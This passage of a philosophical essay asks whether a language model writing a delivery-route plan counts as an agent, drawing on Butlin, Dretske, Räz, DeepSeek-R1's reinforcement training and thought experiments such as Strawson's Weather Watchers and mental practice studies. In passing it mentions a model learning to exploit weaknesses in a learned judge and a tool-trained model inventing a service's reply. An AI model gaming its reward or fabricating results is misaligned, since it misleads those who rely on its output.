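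For example, a bird pecks at some red pellets and likes the taste. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets, so Dretske would say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it. A thermostat also has a state that indicates cold and turns on the heating, but a designer made that connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, has a similar connection made by evolution. On Dretske's view, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts.

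Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin suggests that learning gives a system some independence from what its designers knew, but mostly grants Dretske the point in order to raise a different problem, that the conditions are too permissive.

AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it gave each category a probability for an image, and software then adjusted its parameters to make the correct label more likely. Eventually, a pattern of activity that correlated with pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it only labels pictures.

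Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told DQN the correct move. It had to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it adjusted each estimate in the direction of an error:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that looks best there, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the system plays a game in which fetching a key scores nothing, but then opening a door with it scores 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the system corrects each error in full. After it first opens the door, its estimate for opening the door is 10. The next time it fetches the key, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so its estimate for fetching the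 key rises to 9, even though that action scores no points.

Butlin therefore amends Dretske's account. An agent must have learned to produce its outputs selectively, through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs. The process must also serve to promote some form of feedback, such as a high score, over a whole episode of interaction with the environment. DQN meets this condition, but AlexNet doesn't, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

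### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from an ordinary language model by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and DeepSeek used rules to score only the final answer and the format, not the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to have another network judge the reasoning because a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in such a judge.

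The training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards for the other responses to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage. The software adjusts the parameters to make every token in that response more likely in its context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A separate rule limits the size of each update.

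Suppose DeepSeek had used the van's delivery round as a training question, and all 16 responses began with A-B-C and worked out the 17:10 arrival. Eight then compared this time with C's closing time, and six of those eight answered A-C-B. The other eight skipped the comparison, but two of them still answered A-C-B. Half the answers were right, so the mean reward and the standard deviation were both 0.5. Each right response had an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$.

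The responses with the comparison have an average advantage of $(6 - 2)/8 = 0.5$, and those without it average $-0.5$. The update therefore makes the comparison more likely, although nobody rewarded it directly. If a remark about the van's colour appeared equally often in right and wrong responses, its average advantage would be zero.

A single update can reinforce a useless remark that happens to appear in a correct response. But the software draws tokens partly at random, so responses often share some text and then diverge. Over many samples, training tends to raise the probability of the tokens that lead to better answers from that point on.

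During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to rethink. In experiments on self-correction, however, reasoning models' reflections seldom changed an answer, which is a reason for some caution about that interpretation.

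*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the longer responses result from how training distributes penalties. The version of GRPO it analyses divides each response's advantage equally among its tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of $-1$, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the response has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less per token. It also encourages short right ones more, so the overall effect on length depends partly on how often the model is wrong. If this explanation is right, the model may write some of its second thoughts because of how the formula divides the penalty rather than because they help.

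### Whether the transcript can be the environment

Butlin, writing before DeepSeek-R1, concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. Suppose a training text contains "the van reaches C at 17:10", and the model guesses "16" after "at". The software adjusts the parameters to make "17" more likely, and the next input contains the "17" from the text, not the model's guess. The model's outputs therefore don't affect its inputs during training, though they do when somebody later uses it to write.

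Butlin says a language model needs two things to choose its words for the sake of later ones: training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training included both. Each token became part of the model's next input, and a rule-based reward scored the whole response.

Samineni and colleagues argue, however, that this kind of training is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. This matches the one-step description of the planner's run, with the complete response as the choice. Butlin holds that systems that solve bandit problems are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the state of the environment.

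Butlin's discussion of translation programs supports the same conclusion. Some of these programs use beam search, which compares several partial sentences before producing a complete one. Butlin counts only the complete sentence as an output, so the program does not choose words for their effect on later inputs. If we treat the planner's chain of thought the same way, the planner's only output is its answer.

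Samineni and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, GRPO is close to a form of supervised learning in which the model learns from its own responses after a checker has sorted them into right and wrong. In their experiments on maths problems and number puzzles, the two methods performed about equally well. Calling the training supervised learning doesn't settle whether a reasoning model meets Butlin's condition. AlexNet also learned by supervised learning, but its guesses never affected its next input, whereas a model that learns from its own responses reads what it has written, and this can determine whether it succeeds.

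Giving every token equal credit doesn't settle whether feedback received in training counts, either. Butlin accepts a method called Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. A system using it plays many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each move, and favours the moves with the higher averages. It doesn't need to represent where its moves lead. If the only reward comes at the end and counts in full for earlier moves, the same total follows every move in an episode, so all the moves get equal credit, as the tokens of a response do under GRPO.

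The remaining problem is whether the transcript is an environment at all, which depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The network has very little to learn about such predictable text, but it can learn how it will continue after certain text. For example, once it has written 17:10 beside 17:00, it becomes more likely to find the right order.

The planner's outputs affect its later inputs, and this contributes to success over the episode, so the planner arguably meets the wording of Butlin's condition. But it fits the idea behind the condition less well. Butlin's example of how a language model could act instrumentally is a chatbot that predicts how a user will reply and chooses its words accordingly. The user's reply comes from outside the chatbot, while everything the planner reads after the prompt is its own text.

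Butlin's condition excludes the sorting routine, which also reads back what it has written, because the routine never learned to swap parcels. We can therefore count the network as an agent without counting the routine. But we would still have to count a small network that had learned to sort lists through rewards, which is only slightly easier to accept than counting the routine.

### The same text from four training histories

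Suppose four models each write the planner's chain of thought, word for word, in a text-only run. Butlin's view gives different results for them because they learned to write it in different ways.

| How the model learned | Did its outputs affect its later inputs during training? | Result on Butlin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text that people wrote | No | Not an agent |
| Rewards for correct final answers | Yes, through its own transcript | Agent only if the transcript counts as an environment |
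| Rewards for completing tasks with tools | Yes, through websites, files or other outside systems | Agent, even without the tools |
| Imitating text from a model trained with rewards | No | Not an agent |

The case is strongest for the model trained with tools. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* describes training in which the model alternates between actions and observations and receives a reward only at the end, if it has completed the task. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that leads to useful actions, including some that are useful because of the observations they produce. Zhang and colleagues describe rewards for intermediate steps as well.

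On Butlin's view, a system is still an agent after training ends, because what it learned still explains its outputs. The third model therefore remains an agent in a text-only run, but this doesn't make everything it writes an action or its habits useful there. If it learned to ask a traffic service about bridges, it may still write the query when no service is available. It might then invent a reply, and the driver could be worse off than if the model had never learned to ask.

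DeepSeek produced models of the fourth kind by training smaller models on text from DeepSeek-R1, and reports that they reason well. Butlin discusses a similar case, in which a network learns by supervised learning to copy the moves of a system trained by reinforcement learning. The original system learned the moves because they were useful, but the process that trained the copy was not sensitive to their usefulness. Butlin concludes that the copy isn't an agent.

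DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, first on thousands of example conversations, then with reinforcement learning, then with supervised learning on selected responses and other text, and finally with more reinforcement learning. Some rewards were for writing the chain of thought in one language, and others came from networks that judged whether responses were helpful or safe. If this model wrote "17:10", it would be very hard to say which stage of training explained it.

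### Who controls the mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues for a thesis called "No Agency Without Learning". An agent must control its actions, which requires owning the mechanism that produces them. Räz holds that an agent gains this ownership by learning, from its interaction with the world, which behaviour succeeds.

Räz illustrates this with a program called projective simulation, which can run through remembered or imagined episodes before it acts. In a simple version, a defender sees an arrow and moves left or right to block an attacker. At first, it moves at random. Räz doesn't count these moves as actions, because everything about them comes from the designers or chance. Rewards then make successful moves more likely, and the resulting pattern belongs to the program in a way that the original settings did not. By contrast, a defender that its designers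 programmed to follow the arrows perfectly isn't an agent.

After 250 rounds, the meaning of the arrows reverses. One learning defender's success rate falls from over 90% to under 10%, then gradually recovers. Designers could also program a defender to switch to the other move whenever one fails. This defender would cope with the reversal, and its moves would depend on its history. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because the designers fixed its response to every possible history. For Räz, an agent's mechanism must itself be able to change through interaction with the environment.

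The van's planner lies between these two defenders. Like the programmed one, it follows a fixed rule during the run, because its parameters don't change, but its designers didn't write that rule. If the planner were DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the rule would have developed over 10,400 updates. The case that the planner owns its mechanism is therefore fairly strong if ownership requires only that it acquired the mechanism by learning. The case is weak if the mechanism must still be able to change, unless we count changes in the transcript.

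The planner has almost certainly never seen this delivery round before, so training can explain its answer only if what it learned extends to new problems. Räz describes a game in which every arrow has a colour that has never appeared before. A program that learns a separate response to each combination of colour and direction can only guess, because no combination comes up twice, but one that can treat all left arrows alike learns to play well. Similarly, the planner must have learned something general, such as how to check arrival times against deadlines. We could test this with scheduling problems that look nothing like those in its training.

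### Whether adaptation in training is enough

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent would adapt its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A system can meet this criterion only if it learns of the change before its policy is fixed.

In their example of the mouse on ice, the cheese is usually on the right. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chooses. After enough trials, it would learn to choose left to end up on the right. But if the change affected only one trial, without warning, the mouse would still choose right.

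A reasoning model's policy forms during training. If DeepSeek had rewarded routes for arriving late, training would have produced a model that looked for delays. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the whole training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Because the policy adapts during training, a system that includes the training software and the rewards meets their criterion. This doesn't show that the planner meets it during the run.

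The planner might still satisfy it in another way. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if somebody told them that their actions now had different effects. We can tell the planner this too, as in the case of the driver who reads routes from right to left. One could object that the planner already had a fixed policy for every possible prompt, including one that contains this news. But we could also describe a person as having a fixed tendency to respond to each piece of news. If this description doesn't exclude people, it shouldn't by itself exclude the planner.

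But the planner can adapt in this way only to changes that the prompt mentions or implies. If the driver began reading routes backwards and nobody said so, the planner would keep writing "A-C-B", whereas the mouse would eventually discover a similar change for itself.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying agents because it can give different results for essentially the same situation. The procedure may identify an agent when a model of the situation includes separate variables for how each part works, but not when the model omits them. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree, based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. Both the training process and the text-only run could then be goal-directed to some degree.

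### Whether a past can make a present process agency

Suppose a fault in a computer happens to produce a file identical to the parameters of a reasoning model. The copy would write the same chain of thought and give the same answer about the van, but it would never have been trained. It seems strange that one of two identical processes should be an agent and the other not.

Butlin accepts this result. In a similar case that philosophers discuss, an exact replica of an adult human forms by chance in a swamp, and Butlin thinks the replica would not be an agent at first. Many people would find this much harder to accept than the same conclusion about a file.

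Some properties depend on history. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't genuine money. Whether agency is like this depends on why we want to identify agents. Butlin wants to explain why we can judge an agent's actions as successes or failures, and a history of learning can help with that. Training kept the habits that led to right answers, so an addition error in the planner's text counts as a failure by a standard that comes from its past. The accidental copy would make the same error, but it would have no such standard. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the two will write.

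It may also be hard to tell from a model how it was trained. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the parameters of models after supervised and reinforcement learning, finds very similar structural changes, and concludes that the two methods have essentially the same effect on the parameters. This supports the objection, but the evidence concerns broad patterns, and models that share them can still behave differently.

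Butlin also argues against judging agency by the present process alone. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, so it is hard to tell them apart by their reasoning in the moment. But this argument is weaker for reasoning models, because they can write at length before they answer.

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin gives more weight to what a system does in the moment. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems that search forward with a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The van's planner searches forward when it works out where each route leads. In the earlier paper, Butlin argues that a program that only plans with a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it doesn't learn. The planner got its driving times from the prompt, but how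 it uses them came from training. Its training may therefore explain why it compares routes at all, and its present reasoning may explain why it chose A-C-B today.

### What the word "agent" implies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers conventionally call whatever they train an "agent", before anyone has examined how it works. If we conclude that a model has goals or makes plans because reinforcement learning produces agents, we are relying on the name. "Policy" is a more neutral word for the trained system, since it implies only that the system responds to situations in some regular way, whether by planning several steps ahead or by reacting to each situation as it comes.

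The absence of reinforcement learning doesn't show that a system lacks plans either. A model trained only to predict text may learn to plan, because the text it predicts includes people's plans. To find out which kind of training is more likely to produce planning, we could train copies of the same network in different ways and test how each works.

Butlin's argument doesn't rely on the convention, because it gives reasons why reinforcement learning matters. But an agent in Butlin's sense doesn't have to plan. DQN counts as an agent although it does little reasoning before each move. A model that has only learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's text doesn't count, even if it compares several routes before answering.

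## People and imagined beings who think without acting

An account of agency that excludes the van's planner may also exclude people we would readily call agents. To check, we can compare the planner with people and imagined beings who think without acting, and ask in each case what is missing and whether the text-only run lacks it too.

### A dispatcher who cannot move

Suppose an illness leaves a dispatcher unable to move even her eyes, but awake and able to hear. A colleague reads her the details of the delivery round. She adds up the times, finds that A-B-C reaches C too late and settles on A-C-B. She can't tell anyone, so in one respect she does less than the planner, which gives its answer to a driver.

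Most people would still call her an agent. This is a problem for Franklin and Graesser's definition, which requires an agent's acts to affect what it senses later, since nothing she does can change what she hears. Either the definition is too strict or we have to apply it to her whole life rather than to one afternoon.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. A driver asleep in a chair has the capacity to drive but isn't exercising it. A paralyzed person is a harder case, because the capacity itself seems damaged. On the standard theory, an agent's intentions must be able to cause the right events, but her intention to lift her hand would no longer make it rise. Her intention to check a sum can still make her go through it again, so if checking a sum is an action, she keeps a capacity for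 mental action.

*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) says that a paralysed person remains an agent, although an incapacitated one. Milligan counts a disposition to try as a disposition to act, and the dispatcher would still try to speak if she thought it would help. Paralysis is frustrating partly because such dispositions lead to nothing. The planner, by contrast, never tries and fails to drive the van during its run.

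The dispatcher also draws on her past experience. She may know that the road to C is slow in the late afternoon because she once drove it and arrived late. Her colleague has seen her act on her decisions, which is good evidence that she makes them. But past action doesn't seem to be necessary for agency. If someone had been unable to move since birth, but had learned by listening and could work out the route, it would be hard to deny that this person was an agent merely because they had never moved.

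She can also still perceive, so if the colleague mentions that the bridge is shut, she can change her mind. To bring her closer to a text-only run, we can have the colleague read out the details and go, leaving her to think for an hour without hearing anything more. She then has only those details and her own thoughts to work with, but it would be odd to say that she stops being an agent when the door closes and becomes one again when it opens. Going without feedback for a while therefore doesn't remove agency.

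This doesn't make the planner an agent, because the dispatcher's hour is part of a longer life. She had aims before it began, she will remember her conclusion afterwards, and she may hear whether the parcels arrived. Nothing the planner writes carries over to the next run. But the model's parameters exist before and after the run, so it may be fairer to compare the dispatcher with the model than with a single run. We then have to ask whether the model has a capacity to act that it isn't using.

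### Whether a model without tools has an unused capacity

It is hard to say how having a capacity without using it differs from lacking it, since nothing happens in either case. The philosopher Gary Watson raised this problem about self-control. Two people know they have decisive reason to avoid causing some harm, but neither wants to avoid it. We would ordinarily say that one could have controlled herself and the other could not. Watson doubts this difference is real, because we can't explain why the first person failed without implying that she was unable to succeed.

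Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, replies that we can state the difference by considering how else things might have gone. Someone who has the capacity but fails would have succeeded in many very similar situations, for instance if she had directed her attention differently, while someone who lacks it would have succeeded only in situations that differ much more.

We can apply a similar test to a model trained to use tools but running without any. It could look up the state of the bridge if somebody connected a traffic service and described it in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Connecting the same service to a network with random parameters would achieve nothing until developers trained the network. The trained model therefore has something that the random network lacks.

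However, Smith's alternatives differ in how the person uses her attention and imagination, while ours differ in what surrounds the model. The model may be like a pianist without a piano, who has a skill but no opportunity to use it. Or it may be like a car engine on a workbench, which lacks the capacity to drive because that capacity belongs to the whole car.

According to Milligan, Galen Strawson proposes that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body is not, even though it would applaud if somebody arranged it into Milligan. By this rule, connecting the model to a traffic service gives it an opportunity to act if it is already an agent, but if the connection is what makes it an agent, the model on its own had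 no disposition to act. To apply the rule, we would need to know whether the unconnected model is an agent, which is what we wanted to find out.

Under Milligan's stricter rule, the trigger also can't include a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or which acts would bring it about. Otherwise Gandhi would count as disposed to commit murder, because he would have done so if he had come to think it desirable. The prompt usually tells a model which tools it has. If we treat that information as a belief, a model that would query the traffic service only after the prompt mentions it has at most a disposition to acquire a disposition. A model that writes queries about bridges even when no service exists already has the disposition to try, and it is more like the paralysed dispatcher because it produces a command and nothing happens.

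We can learn more by connecting the model to several unfamiliar services, with only a description of each, and connecting other models to the same services. If this model can use nearly all of them and the others mostly fail, much of the skill lies in the model, and it is like the pianist. If it succeeds only with software that corrects its requests and retries the failed ones, it is more like the engine. Even a model with the pianist's kind of capacity doesn't use it in a text-only run.

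### The Weather Watchers

The paralysed dispatcher can still try to move. Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines beings called Weather Watchers who can't even try. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But they lack the physiology for any behaviour and have no disposition to behave. A Weather Watcher might see clouds gathering and want the sun to come out, but nobody else could ever tell that it saw or wanted anything.

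Strawson invented the Weather Watchers to attack what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory of desire, which it says is the most widely held. On this theory, if Nora wants tea, all that is essential to her desire is that she is disposed to get some. Her pleasure at the thought of tea usually accompanies the desire but isn't part of it. If the Weather Watchers are possible, the theory is false, because they want sunshine without being disposed to do anything.

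To argue against defining pain by behaviour, Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined people who feel pain but never show or admit it. Unlike the Weather Watchers, who have no behaviour to suppress, these people hide their pain.

The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires, because someone can desire something only if there is something she can do. This seems too strict, since a bereaved person may desperately want someone back while knowing that nothing can bring them back. But grief usually disposes people to do other things, so Milligan offers a calmer case. A man's friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He can do nothing to make it water, and he need not feel frustrated about this. Milligan says that the friendship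 gives this otherwise idle wish a "borrowed seriousness".

Milligan's case makes it plausible that someone can desire something without being disposed to bring it about. But the man is disposed to do many other things, such as ask how the paper is going, and this is part of why we believe he cares. The Weather Watchers have never been disposed to do anything, and one could accept Milligan's case and still doubt that such a being could want something.

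Another objection is that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions, since they would act if they had suitable bodies. Strawson's rule is meant to block this objection, because giving them such bodies would turn them into agents. Milligan cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the response that the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one is a quibble. Milligan answers that the distinction matters when we judge people's characters. Someone who is disposed to kill is corrupt, while someone who could merely acquire that disposition is at worst morally weak.

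Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that Strawson's story succeeds against the view that wanting is a disposition to act. But he finds little argument for Strawson's alternative, that wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and other such feelings. The objection matters for the planner because, if desires need not involve dispositions to act, we need some other way to tell whether a system has them, and feelings are much harder to detect than behaviour.

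Strawson's Weather Watchers have rich mental lives but no public behaviour. His story is about minds rather than agency, so it doesn't directly support calling the planner an agent. If an agent is a being with the capacity to act, the Weather Watchers have minds without being agents, unless purely mental acts count. The story leaves room for such acts because it excludes only public behaviour. A Weather Watcher who estimates when a cloud will cover the sun may be doing something, just as a person doing mental arithmetic is.

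The planner also differs from the Weather Watchers in that it receives one prompt and then answers, while they go on sensing and never produce an answer. More importantly, Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have experiences. Elsewhere in *Mental Reality*, he uses "mental being" only for a being that is capable of experience, and holds that nothing else has mental properties. One of his examples is a machine that sorts shapes by letting circular ones fall through a round hole and square ones through a slightly smaller square hole. We tend to call sorting shapes a mental ability when a person does it, but not when this machine does.

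Strawson presents the importance of experience as an intuition rather than an argument, and says it would be foolish to claim that no machine could ever have experience. But on his terms, anyone who uses the Weather Watchers to argue that the planner has desires must first show that the planner has experiences, and producing a good delivery route doesn't show that.

### Dreaming of the road

When someone dreams of driving to C, her mind supplies both the turn of the steering wheel and the open bridge she seems to find. The planner is similar in that the same network writes both the route and the arrival times.

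Dreams don't always go as the dreamer wants, even lucid dreams, in which she knows she is dreaming and has some control over what happens. In *Improvement of darts performance following lucid dream practice depends on the number*, Schädlich, Erlacher and Schredl (2017) had people practise darts in lucid dreams in a sleep laboratory. How much the participants improved depended on how many distractions came up in the dream.

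The dreamer's case bears on the suggestion that an environment must be able to stop a system from carrying out its choices, as the ice stops the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example. A dream can interfere with what the dreamer sets out to do, so it passes this test better than a transcript does. But that interference gives her no information about the street outside. Even if the planner's text contained surprises and setbacks, they wouldn't by themselves connect the planner to the road.

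The comparison fails in other ways. A sleeper still senses some of the outside world, since the sound of an alarm clock can enter a dream. In laboratory studies, lucid dreamers have moved their eyes in an agreed pattern to signal when they began a dreamed action. After waking, the sleeper can also go and look at the bridge. A text-only run has no equivalent of these. But the planner can label its predictions as predictions, whereas most dreamers believe that what they dream is real.

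### Practising without moving

Athletes and musicians often rehearse a skill in their heads. If this improves their later performance, simulated consequences can be useful after the thinking ends. Individual studies of mental practice had given conflicting results, and some researchers used the term for almost any kind of mental preparation. Driskell et al. (1994), in *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance*, therefore combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, counting only rehearsal of a task in thought before performing it. They found that mental practice had a positive and statistically significant effect, which depended partly on the type of task and the time between practice and performance.

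A later meta-analysis, *The effects of imagery interventions in sports*, puts the average effect at $d = 0.431$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.298 to 0.563. The measure $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{imagery}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The average person who used imagery did better than about 67% of the comparison group, if the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Without any effect, the figure would be 50%. The average effect includes outcomes such as motivation as well as performance, so it doesn't measure improved skill alone. *Does mental practice still enhance performance*, which updates the 1994 analysis with 37 studies, notes that the size of the effect is still in dispute.

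Practice in lucid dreams is the more extreme case, because the dreamer isn't looking at the real target. Erlacher and Schredl (2010), in *Practicing a motor task in a lucid dream enhances subsequent performance*, had 40 people toss 10-cent coins into a cup at home, 20 times in the evening and 20 times the next morning. Half tried to practise in a lucid dream during the night, and the rest either practised physically or didn't practise. Only seven of the 20 managed to dream the task. Their average rose from 3.7 hits to 5.3, while the average for the other 13 fell from 3.4 to 2.9. Physical practice produced the largest gain.

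With only seven people, luck alone would typically change the average by about one hit between evening and morning if each toss had roughly a one in five chance of success. The researchers also didn't choose who would succeed in having the dream, so the seven may have differed from the other 13 in other ways, such as how well they slept. Erlacher and Schredl acknowledge that the design can't separate learning from motivation. People who had managed to dream about the cup may have tried harder in the morning.

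A follow-up, *Effectiveness of motor practice in lucid dreams* (2016), compared 68 people in four groups on tapping a sequence with their fingers. Brain Blogger's *Can You Improve Physical Skills While Dreaming?* (2016) gives the average improvements in both experiments:

| Task | Lucid dream practice | Physical practice | Waking mental practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing coins | 43% | 88% | Not tested |
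| Finger tapping | 20% | 17% | 12% |

The three improvements in finger tapping did not differ significantly from one another. The two tasks may also require different knowledge. Tapping a sequence quickly requires knowing the order well, which a person can rehearse without new information about the world, while tossing a coin into a cup requires knowing how far a given flick will send it. This could explain why dreaming did as well as physical practice for tapping but only about half as well for coins, though with samples this small the pattern may be chance.

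When imagined practice improves someone's aim, it probably relies on a forward model that earlier movements have made accurate. Suppose each extra unit of effort sends a coin 10 centimetres further, and the cup is 150 centimetres away. A woman who has learned this from real throws imagines using 12 units and sees the coin fall 30 centimetres short. She corrects to 15 units, which would also get a real coin into the cup. Another woman wrongly expects 12 centimetres per unit, so her imagined throws succeed at 12.5 units, but a real coin thrown with that effort lands 25 centimetres short. More imagined throws wouldn't reveal the mistake, just as rechecking the van's route wouldn't reveal the roadworks. Erlacher and Schredl's dreamers had thrown 20 real coins that same evening, so they had recently seen how their throws turned out.

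A language model that predicts where a coin will land has learned about coins from people's writing, not from throwing them. Its predictions may still be good, since people have written a great deal about how objects move. Training a model with tools also gives it experience closer to the first woman's, but only of commands and their results. That experience would help it much more in predicting what a program will do than in predicting how long a van will take to reach C.

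The comparison also fails because the planner keeps nothing from one run to the next, however many times it goes over the delivery round. Practice changes people, and the experiments measured that change hours later. Developers could train the model on its own output, but unless somebody had checked that output against the right answers, the training could reinforce its mistakes as well as its successes.
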